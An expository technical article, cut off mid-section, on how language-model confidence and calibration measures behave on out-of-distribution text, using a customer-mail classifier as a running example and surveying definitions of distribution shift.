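# Out-of-distribution text and language models: why calibration on familiar data can fail on new data

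## Confidence, calibration and unfamiliar text

A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. When it answers a question or classifies a document, its confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer. The model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model that is calibrated on one collection of text may not be calibrated on another. Text from the same source as the data used to train or calibrate the model is in-distribution (ID), and text from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD).

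Suppose a company sorts customer messages with a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list such as billing, delivery or returns. The company trained the classifier on last year's messages but has since launched a new product. Some messages about the product are ordinary billing complaints that contain an unfamiliar name, while others raise issues that no label covers. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in dialogue systems, which developers train on a finite set of requests but which then receive an endless variety of them. The company wants to forward high-confidence messages automatically and have a person read the rest. Whether this is safe depends on how often labels assigned with a confidence of, for example, 0.9 are correct for the new messages.

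Developers usually build such a classifier in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network on a very large amount of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict missing or following words. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller labelled set, here last year's messages with the correct department attached. With larger recent models, a user can skip fine-tuning and describe the labels in a prompt. Because the two stages use different data, text that is familiar from one can be new to the other. For example, the new product's vocabulary may be common in the pretraining data but absent from last year's messages.

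### Where the confidence comes from

A fine-tuned classifier computes one number for each label $k$, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the largest of these serves as the confidence:

$$\hat p=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and obtained a confidence of 91% (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). A high softmax value is therefore poor evidence that the input resembles anything in the training data.

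A model that writes its answer produces a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The probability of an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to an input $x$ is the product of the token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores, so researchers often use the geometric mean $p(y\mid x)^{1/n}$ instead, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Both measures depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, across five open models and four question-answering datasets. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

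The third source is a number that the model states when the prompt asks for one. It is available even where a commercial interface withholds token probabilities, but it tends to be coarse. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the open model Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values over a whole dataset of film-review sentences, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. By rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its answers they reached 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To get to 98% they had to reject 39.7%, because no threshold lay in between. (Researchers also sample several answers and use the share that agree, which costs several runs of the model.)

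### Calibration and its measures

Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer to a message $X$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $f(X)$ be the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence $p$ that occurs,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=p]=p$$

The expectation on the left is taken over a distribution of messages and their correct labels, so it can change when the mail changes, even if $f$ does not. The condition applies only to the label that the classifier picked. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, distinguishes it from stricter versions that require correct probabilities for every class. For a system that forwards each message to one department, the weaker condition covers most of what matters.

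Nobody can verify the condition exactly with finitely many messages. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions sit in each bin, which the expected calibration error (ECE) takes into account:

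$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number.

Suppose the company checks 100 familiar messages. The classifier gave 50 of them a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those answers are right. It gave the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 are right. Accuracy equals confidence in both bins, so ECE is 0. The company then checks 100 messages about the new product. The classifier again gave 50 a confidence of 0.9 and 50 a confidence of 0.6, but now 30 and 25 are right, counting any message that fits no label as wrong. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. The confidences are identical in the two batches, so the company could not have detected the change from them alone.

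Real models show gaps of this kind. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to choose the most likely continuation of a sentence. Its ECE rose from 1.76% on text from the training source to 11.93% on HellaSWAG, a harder dataset designed to be difficult for pretrained models, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 42%. Calibration figures are often missing for newer models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

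ECE can be 0 even when the confidences don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the classifier labels the familiar mail as before but gives every message a confidence of 0.75, its average accuracy, then 75% of the answers at that confidence are right and ECE is again 0. But the company can no longer use the confidences to decide which messages to forward and which to hand to a person. Forecasters call the missing property sharpness. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. The forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a particular day.

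The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, does register the loss:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split its expected value into three parts. Write $a$ for the accuracy among answers with confidence $\hat p$, and $r$ for the chance of being right given the full input. Then

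$$\mathbb{E}[\text{BS}]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p-a)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-r)^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(1-r)\bigr]$$

The first term measures miscalibration, the second measures information about the input that is missing from the confidence score, and the third measures the uncertainty that remains even when the whole input is known. In their example, the chance is 0.9 for half the cases and 0.1 for the other half. A constant score of 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, but its second term is 0.16. For the company's classifier, the Brier score rises from 0.165 on familiar mail to 0.295 on the new mail. Miscalibration accounts for 0.05 of the rise, and the other 0.08 would remain after any correction that only replaces the scores 0.9 and 0.6 with other values.

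The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures ranking alone. Applied to confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halving every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged because only the order counts.

| Confidence and mail | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
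|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, familiar mail | 0.75 | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| Classifier, new mail | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.295 | 0.55 |
| Constant 0.75, familiar mail | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| Constant 0.75, new mail | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.288 | 0.50 |

On the new mail, the constant confidence has a slightly better Brier score than the classifier's own confidence. The classifier's confidence only weakly separates correct classifications from incorrect ones there, and its extra overconfidence at 0.9 worsens the score more than that separation improves it.

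A model may answer the same question correctly in one sample and wrongly in the next, so for generated answers $Y$ can be either the correctness of a single answer or the model's chance of answering correctly. If the model is right in 60% of samples, a confidence of 0.6 has an expected Brier score of 0.24 under the first definition and 0 under the second. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that the two scores always differ by the variance of correctness across samples, so they are not directly comparable.

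The simplest correction for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat q=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities together and a $T$ below 1 pushes them apart. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the highest likelihood to the correct labels in a held-out set. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut ECE from 6.63% to 1.84% on a dataset of film-review sentences. They explicitly assumed that the held-out set and the later test data come from the same distribution. This assumption matters in the company's case. If its classifier had only two labels, a temperature of about 5.4 would turn 0.9 into 0.60 and 0.6 into 0.52. This would lower ECE on the new mail from 0.20 to 0.01, but raise it on the familiar mail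 from 0 to 0.19.

Studies using these measures give mixed results on which source of confidence is best calibrated. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, with hardly any difference between the two in English. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. That comparison favours token probabilities because the researchers had already temperature-scaled them. After they recalibrated stated confidence too, its error fell to between 0.005 and 0.032. The ranking of the sources can also depend on the prompt. When Kim and Kang moved the same answer from one prompt to another, the source with the lower ECE switched in 8 of their 20 pairings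 of model and dataset.

### Right answers, right confidence and familiar inputs

A single answer can be checked for correctness, but checking confidence takes a group of messages, because even a calibrated classifier gets one in ten of its answers at 0.9 confidence wrong. Whether a message is unfamiliar depends on where it came from, not on how well the classifier handled it. A billing complaint about the new product can be unfamiliar and still get the correct label, with a confidence that matches the classifier's accuracy on similar messages.

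Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the largest softmax probability on two separate tasks, detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. AUROC also applies to the second task, where it is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. For a classifier of film reviews, low confidence detected the classifier's own errors with an AUROC of 0.82 and reviews of other products with an AUROC of 0.95. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, ran a similar test on RoBERTa, using film reviews for fine-tuning and Yelp reviews of businesses as the unfamiliar text. The AUROC was 0.575, barely better than guessing. The earlier classifier had no pretraining, which probably explains much of the difference. RoBERTa labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, against 93.8% of the film reviews, so good calibration gave no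 reason for its confidence to fall. Good calibration can thus make confidence a worse detector of unfamiliar text when the model is still accurate on that text.

A dedicated detector computes an OOD score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Many papers summarise such a detector by its false-positive rate at 95%, but they define this rate in two opposite ways. Lang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Arora and colleagues set it so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake. Both definitions are still in use, the first in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) and the second in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026).

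The difference can be large. Suppose a detector gives 100 familiar messages 60 low scores, 35 medium and 5 high, and gives 100 new ones 5 low, 5 medium and 90 high. If the company flags only the high scores, 95 familiar messages pass and so do 10 new ones, a rate of 10%. To catch 95 of the new messages, it must flag the medium scores too, which also flags 40 familiar messages, a rate of 40%. The AUROC is the same under either convention. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, noticed that the convention differs without explanation between papers that cite one another, and they add a subscript to the metric's name to show which class counts as positive.

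## Deciding which text counts as out-of-distribution

Before the company can compare its classifier's calibration on familiar and unfamiliar messages, it needs a rule for telling them apart. Researchers use at least four. Depending on the rule, a text counts as out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source, is improbable under the training distribution, fits none of the known labels, or is misclassified by the model. These rules often disagree about the same message, so the company has to choose where to draw the boundary.

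### Four places to draw the line

The easiest rule to apply is to classify text by its source. In the formal version of this rule, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when inputs $X$ and their correct labels $K$ have the same joint distribution as in training, $P_{\text{train}}(X,K)=P_{\text{test}}(X,K)$, and OOD otherwise. Nobody knows these distributions, so researchers usually treat the held-out part of the training dataset as familiar and some other dataset as unfamiliar. They can do this without running a model, because each text comes with a record of its origin. But two datasets with different names may contain much the same kind of text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes that the word "domain" has no precise definition, and that researchers have applied it to fiction, telephone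 calls, biomedical writing and the dialects of different communities. The formal definition also compares whole distributions, so it cannot classify a single message that could have come from either source.

A rule based on probability does apply to single texts. The company could train a language model on last year's mail and treat every message whose probability $p(x)$ falls below some threshold as OOD. This requires neither labels nor a record of origin. However, a message can be improbable without being new. Let $q(x)$ be its probability under the new mail and $\pi$ the share of new mail in the inbox. By Bayes' rule,

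$$P(\text{new}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}$$

A long, rambling complaint might have $p(x)=10^{-300}$ and $q(x)=10^{-303}$. If half the mail is new, the chance that this complaint is new is only about 0.1%, even though its probability under the familiar mail is tiny. Computing the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ requires a model of the new mail, which the company usually lacks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty, or on an input's distance from the training data in the model's internal features, because neither quantity measures whether an input is OOD. They argue that estimating $p(x)$ also has fundamental limits.

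According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work in the field instead counts an input as OOD if its label does not occur in the training data. Lang and colleagues formalise this by adding one extra class to the known ones, for everything that belongs to none of them. The advantage is clarity, because an annotator can decide whether any department handles a request, and if none does, the classifier is certain to be wrong. But the rule ignores everything else that may have changed. A billing complaint about the new product counts as familiar even if the product's name never occurred in training.

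The fourth rule is based on the model's errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should reject all others. Their experiments used images, but the argument does not depend on that. When they brightened photographs step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, and no step marks the point where the photographs become OOD. They also simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the true origin of every image. Even when all the unfamiliar images belonged to unknown classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in the median case, because those errors occurred on familiar images. Their rule requires correct answers to check against, however, and the boundary moves whenever someone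 retrains the model.

Four messages to the company show how far the rules diverge:

| Message | Different source (new product) | Improbable under last year's mail | No label fits | Classifier errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing complaint about the new product, sent to billing | Yes | Depends on the threshold | No | No |
| Question about pairing the new product with a phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
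| Delivery complaint about an old product, in rhyme, sent to delivery | No | Yes | No | No |
| Plain returns request for an old product, sent to billing | No | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns make poor definitions for a study of calibration because they fix the model's accuracy in advance. If we define OOD text as text the model gets wrong, its accuracy on that text is zero, so the only calibrated confidence is zero. The same holds for text that no label fits. Definitions by source or probability don't fix the accuracy, so a study can test whether a confidence of 0.9 still means 90% accuracy. The company therefore does best to define unfamiliar mail by its source, and to record separately whether a label fits and whether the classifier was right.

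### Background and semantic features

Text from a new source can differ from the old in ways that matter for the task and in ways that don't. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He divide the features of a text $x$ accordingly. Semantic features $\phi_s$ help to predict the label. Background features $\phi_b$ have the same distribution whatever the label $k$ is:

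$$\phi(x)=[\phi_s(x);\,\phi_b(x)],\qquad p(\phi_b(x)\mid k)=p(\phi_b(x))$$

A sentiment classifier faces a background shift when it moves from film reviews to book reviews. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay roughly the same, but "book" replaces "movie". An example of a semantic shift is a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system. The request may be in the same polite English as the others, but it belongs to a class that the training data did not contain.

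If the two sets of features are also independent within each label, Bayes' rule shows what an ideal classifier does with them:

$$p(k\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_b(x)\mid k)\,p(\phi_s(x)\mid k)\,p(k)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s(x)\mid k)\,p(k)$$

The background factor is equal for all labels, so it cancels when the label probabilities are computed. A film review and a book review with the same semantic features therefore get the same label probabilities, and the classifier's confidence does not reflect the change of topic. The probability $p(x)$ depends on both kinds of feature, which is why it usually detected background shifts better than confidence did in the paper's experiments, while confidence usually detected semantic shifts better.

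Whether a feature is background or semantic depends on the task. The name of the company's new product is background if the classifier sorts messages by department, but semantic if it sorts them by product. Some words don't fit neatly into either category. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but criticism of a car's steering, so its bearing on the label depends on the topic. Arora and colleagues describe the split as a simplification, note that background and semantic shifts often happen together, and classify each pair of datasets by the more prominent shift.

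Arora and colleagues leave out inputs meant for a different task, which they consider unrealistic because users usually know what a system is for. In earlier experiments, researchers had used such inputs, for instance by fine-tuning a classifier on sentiment and taking sentence pairs from a logical inference dataset as the unfamiliar text. The assumption that users know what a system is for is plausible for a form labelled "write your review here", but less so for a general chat window, where people can type anything.

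Authors use the term "semantic shift" differently. Lang and colleagues restrict it to new classes, whereas Arora and colleagues also include film reviews that annotators minimally edited to reverse their sentiment. Tamang and colleagues apply it to any change in the probability of a label given the input, which is better treated separately as conditional shift. A report of "robustness to semantic shift" can therefore refer to quite different tests.

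### Separable text and harmful text

A second classifier can show that new text comes from a different distribution than the old, but not whether the difference will reduce a model's accuracy. Arora and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts to predict which dataset each text came from, using 80% of the mixed texts for training and the rest for testing. It separated the film reviews in SST-2 from the Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 0.998, although RoBERTa had lost no accuracy between the two.

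In the inference datasets SNLI and RTE, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. These datasets were just as easy to separate, but the outcome was very different.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Separability (AUROC) | Accuracy on familiar text | Accuracy on new text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.998 | 93.8% | 94.4% | +0.6 |
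| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.998 | 98.2% | 88.9% | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.998 | 90.1% | 67.5% | −22.6 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.997 | 75.1% | 82.0% | +6.9 |

Separability is a property of a pair of datasets, so it is about the same in both directions, but the change in accuracy depends on the direction. Moving from Yelp to SST-2 lowers accuracy by 9.3 points, while the reverse move does not lower it, so no measure of separability alone could have predicted the loss.

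Some text is harder than other text, so a fall in accuracy is not a clean measure of harm either. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE gets only 75.1% of RTE right. Measured against that model, the one trained on SNLI loses 7.6 points instead of 22.6, though this probably understates the loss because RTE has a small training set. By the same standard, the move from SST-2 to Yelp does cause harm, because a model fine-tuned on Yelp gets 98.2% of Yelp right, 3.8 points more than the model trained on SST-2's film reviews.

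Out-of-distribution text can also cause errors while being hard to distinguish from familiar text. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on the five most frequent categories of a news dataset and used articles from the remaining 36 as OOD text. Every label the news classifier gave to these articles was necessarily wrong, yet the word-count classifier separated the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.72. A stronger classifier might separate them better, but the result shows that a crude check for unfamiliar vocabulary can miss a shift that makes every answer wrong.

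### Choosing test sets that differ

Many published robustness tests use datasets that researchers picked for their popularity. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that these "OOD" test sets often resemble the training set or present little challenge. To measure resemblance, they used SimCSE, a model that maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors. They averaged the vectors of each dataset and computed the cosine similarity between the averages, on a scale where 100 means identical. SST and IMDb, two film review datasets that researchers often use as familiar and unfamiliar text, scored 84.6.

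Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD datasets. They chose these by three rules:

- The training dataset should be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task and not just the habits of one source.
- The OOD datasets should come from different text sources, at most one from each, and have low similarity scores.
- Among the remaining candidates, the one on which a model trained on the familiar data loses the most accuracy has priority.

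For sentiment, the training data were Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. The datasets chosen as out-of-distribution were tweets, film reviews and DynaSent, a collection that includes sentences people wrote to fool sentiment models.

The BOSS figures also show why similarity cannot replace a test of accuracy. DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon reviews (57.3) than Yelp is (49.2), but the model trained on Amazon got 47% of DynaSent right and 89% of Yelp. The selection rule also favours datasets with large losses in accuracy. This suits a stress test, but it means the average loss on BOSS is likely to overstate what a model would lose on an arbitrary new source. A company that wants to know how its classifier will do on next month's mail needs to test it on a sample of that mail, even if the sample turns out to be easy.

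A model's accuracy on one out-of-distribution test set may not predict its accuracy on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on one inference dataset and tested them on seven others. The largest OPT model, trained on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI, which collects sentence pairs from many genres, but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. To test whether models that do unusually well on one new dataset also do so on another, they predicted accuracy on each new dataset from accuracy on familiar text at many checkpoints during training, then correlated the prediction errors between datasets. The correlation between the same two datasets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and larger models showed no clearer pattern. A claim that a model "generalises out of distribution"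 is therefore incomplete without the names of the test sets.

### Models trained on vast and undisclosed text

So far the training data has been a known, labelled dataset, but outsiders often cannot inspect the text on which a large model was pretrained. Boglioni and colleagues used two methods to check whether the test sets were in their models' pretraining data, and in most cases got no clear answer. Even OLMo2, whose developers publish its training data, was difficult to check because the dataset is so large. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the only confirmed shift for large pretrained models is one of time, in text published after the pretraining data ends. The model cannot have been pretrained on that text, but the text may still be of a familiar kind, such as a new hotel review that reads like older ones.

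One response is to define OOD text by a system's intended use. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, call the boundary of web-scale training data blurry and instead treat a request as OOD if it falls outside the scope a provider has set for a system. They distinguish far-OOD requests, which differ in both subject and style, from near-OOD requests, which look like legitimate ones but have a different intent. This boundary is usable, but because the provider sets it, it does not show what the model has or has not learned.

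For *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built a model whose training data they controlled. They trained a small version of GPT-2, with 25 million parameters, from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. They then took other stories from the collection and put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or getting the capitalisation wrong. The model read text character by character, so a typo could not also change how the word splits into tokens. Because the training stories had almost no typos, the researchers knew which text was out-of-distribution, and they could control how far it departed from the training data by changing the share of words with typos.

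To see how the model processed these inputs, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that approximates the model's internal activation vector $h$ as a combination $Dz$ of entries from a large learned dictionary $D$. The training penalises large coefficients $z$, so that only a few entries, called features, are active for any one token. With a typo in every word, the stories activated nearly 30% more distinct features in the sixth layer than the same stories without typos, and the number grew almost in proportion to the share of misspelt words. The researchers combined the two signs of trouble, poor reconstruction and unusual features, in an energy score:

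$$F(h)=\frac{\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training text and $p_i$ is the share of training examples in which feature $i$ was active. A feature that was active half the time adds nothing, while one that was active 1% of the time adds about 4.6 times its strength.

The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. Changes of style also raised it, to 558.0 for modern poems and 600.4 for Shakespeare. But with typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training text. Even when the experimenters know which inputs are out-of-distribution, the score changes gradually, with no sharp cutoff.

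For Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model with a broad training set, scores averaged 771.8 on clean stories and 858.9 on stories with typos in 80% of the words. The two sets of scores overlapped more than in the small model, which Suresh and colleagues attribute to typos that were probably in Llama's pretraining data. They also used an existing autoencoder for Llama, which had learned its dictionary from chat conversations. A high score may therefore mean that the text differed from the autoencoder's training data, not from Llama's.

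On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, typos in 5% of the words of each question lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. Typos are common on the web, so these questions would hardly count as out-of-distribution for either model if judged by source. A model's accuracy can therefore drop even on the kinds of text it saw in pretraining.

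### Text that the model writes itself

When a model writes a long answer, most of the text before each new token may be its own. An undated forum post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, argues that this is a distribution shift. During training, the model reads documents by people who know things it does not. If a physicist writes that a method is standard, later sentences will probably agree, so the model learns to treat earlier text as evidence about the world. During generation, an unfamiliar detail in its own text is one the model made up. The detail contains no outside information, but the model has learned to rely on it anyway.

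The post links this to overconfidence. Developers train chat models to write as an expert would, and experts seldom contradict what they said a paragraph earlier. So a model that has invented a detail will continue as if it came from a reliable source.

The shift may not be visible in the wording. Suppose a model produced the same texts as human writers, in the same proportions. The distribution of the text would be unchanged, but the relation between what the text claims and what is true could still differ. In the terms of Tamang and colleagues, the joint distribution would then change while the input distribution stayed the same, and a detector that checks only for unusual text would miss the shift.

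The post reports no experiment. It acknowledges that a model can also use its own text to recall things it knows, and a commenter objects that the reasoning model o1 sometimes stops, identifies a missing fact and works it out. A direct test would use model-written and human-written versions of the same passage, check the facts in each, and compare the model's confidence in its continuation with the continuation's accuracy.

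A model's output can also change its later input by changing what people write. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that users adapt their prompts to a model's answers and that these exchanges can shape later training data. If the company's customers learn that the word "refund" gets a quick reply, more of them will use it, whatever their problem is. The boundary the company drew in January between familiar and out-of-distribution mail may therefore no longer be accurate in June.

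### Writing the shift down before the test

These difficulties are manageable if the people running a test commit themselves in advance. A short written record is enough:

1. Name the reference text and its dates. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* keeps pretraining data, fine-tuning data and test data apart, and the record should state which of the first two the new text is being compared with. If the pretraining data is undisclosed, make no claim about it.
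2. Name the new text, with its source and dates. For a model that writes its answers, include the prompt, the tools it can use and the scoring rule, all of which can change while the questions stay the same.
3. List the features expected to change, and mark each as background or semantic for this particular task. Decide how to score a text that no label fits.
4. Fix the rule that puts each text on one side of the line before looking at any of the model's answers or confidences.
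5. Plan to report separability and accuracy separately, on more than one new source if possible, and compare the accuracy with that of a model trained on the new text where one exists.

The company might record last year's labelled mail as the reference and every March message that mentions the new product as the new text. It would treat the product's name and vocabulary as background, and requests that no department handles as a semantic shift. Those requests would count as errors and have their own line in the results. Two employees would assign the correct departments without seeing the classifier's output, and the comparison set would be March mail about the old products.

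## Why calibration on familiar text does not carry over

Calibration depends on the mail as well as on the classifier. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, accordingly call the requirement "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property" of the model. Let $r_D(x)$ be the chance that the classifier's answer to message $x$ is right when the mail has distribution $D$. The accuracy at confidence $p$ is the average of this chance over the messages that receive $p$:

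$$\mathbb{E}_D[Y\mid f(X)=p]=\mathbb{E}_D[r_D(X)\mid f(X)=p]$$

The average can move because $r_D$ itself changes, or because a different mix of messages now receives the same confidence. As an example of the second cause, suppose the company's classifier gives 100 familiar messages a confidence of 0.9. Of these, 75 raise a single issue, and the classifier gets 72 of them right. The other 25 raise several issues, and it gets 18 of them right. That makes 90 right answers out of 100, which matches the confidence. Among the next 100 messages with a confidence of 0.9, 25 raise a single issue and 75 raise several. If the classifier is as accurate on each type as before, it gets 24 + 54 = 78 right.

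Changing the mix of messages would be harmless if every message with a confidence of 0.9 had a 90% chance of a right answer, but calibration only requires those chances to average 90%. For the 100 familiar messages, the variance of the individual chances, which is the component of the Brier score that measures missing information, is only about 0.011, but it was enough to allow a gap of 12 points.

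### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts between familiar text (the source) and new text (the target) by what stays the same. Here $P_s$ is the source distribution, $P_t$ is the target distribution, and $K$ is the correct label.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change but $P_t(K\mid X)=P_s(K\mid X)$. The growing share of messages with several issues is an example, provided that each message still belongs to the same department. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes an extreme case. It replaces 2,000 Portuguese requests with the same requests in other languages and keeps the correct intents. A model fine-tuned in Portuguese lost up to 40.2 points of accuracy, with the largest loss in Amharic. Covariate shift can also leave a model underconfident. In a synthetic example from *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020), 70–80% of the source points in one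 band of scores were positive, matching their scores, but nearly all of the target points in that band were positive.

Under **label shift**, the label frequencies change but the distribution of text within each label does not, so $P_t(X\mid K)=P_s(X\mid K)$. After the holidays, for example, returns might rise from 20% to 50% of the mail while the wording of each kind of message stays the same. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is a return are now four times as high. A message that had a 60% chance of being a return now has an 86% chance, so a confidence of 0.6 is too low, while a confidence of 0.8 that a message belongs elsewhere is too high because the chance has fallen from 80% to 50%.

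Under **conditional shift**, $P_t(K\mid X)\neq P_s(K\mid X)$, so the same words call for different labels. Suppose none of the company's old products had a battery. A customer who wrote "I have a problem with the charge" was then almost certainly complaining about a bill. If the new product has a battery, the same sentence may come from someone who wants to return the product. Label shift also changes the probability of a label given the input, but the new label frequencies determine by how much, whereas conditional shift generally has no such limit.

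The company may be unable to tell which shift it faces by looking at the new messages. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which this is impossible, and a version of it fits the company's mail. Of 1,000 familiar messages, 500 are about returns and 500 about billing. The word "refund" occurs in 450 of the returns messages and 150 of the billing messages. A classifier that looks only for this word picks returns with confidence 0.75 when it finds the word and billing with confidence 0.875 when it doesn't, and both confidences are correct. In the next 1,000 messages, "refund" occurs in 780. People may simply be using the word more often, with the same meaning as before, which is covariate shift. Alternatively, returns may have risen to 80% of the mail, which is label shift and produces exactly the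 same count.

| Explanation | Accuracy at confidence 0.75 | Accuracy at confidence 0.875 | Overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 75.0% | 87.5% | 77.8% | 0 |
| Label shift | 92.3% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 0.19 |

The labelled old mail and the unlabelled new mail fit both rows equally well. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source and the unlabelled target, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if further assumptions single out one $P_t(K\mid X)$.

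### The same scores with opposite meanings

Afrin and Shihab construct a starker case. They study judges, which are language models that grade answers written by other models. A judge gives each answer a score $S$, the probability it assigns to the answer being correct, and $Y$ is 1 if the answer is in fact correct. They define calibration error as

$$\text{CE}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]-S\bigr|\,\bigr]$$

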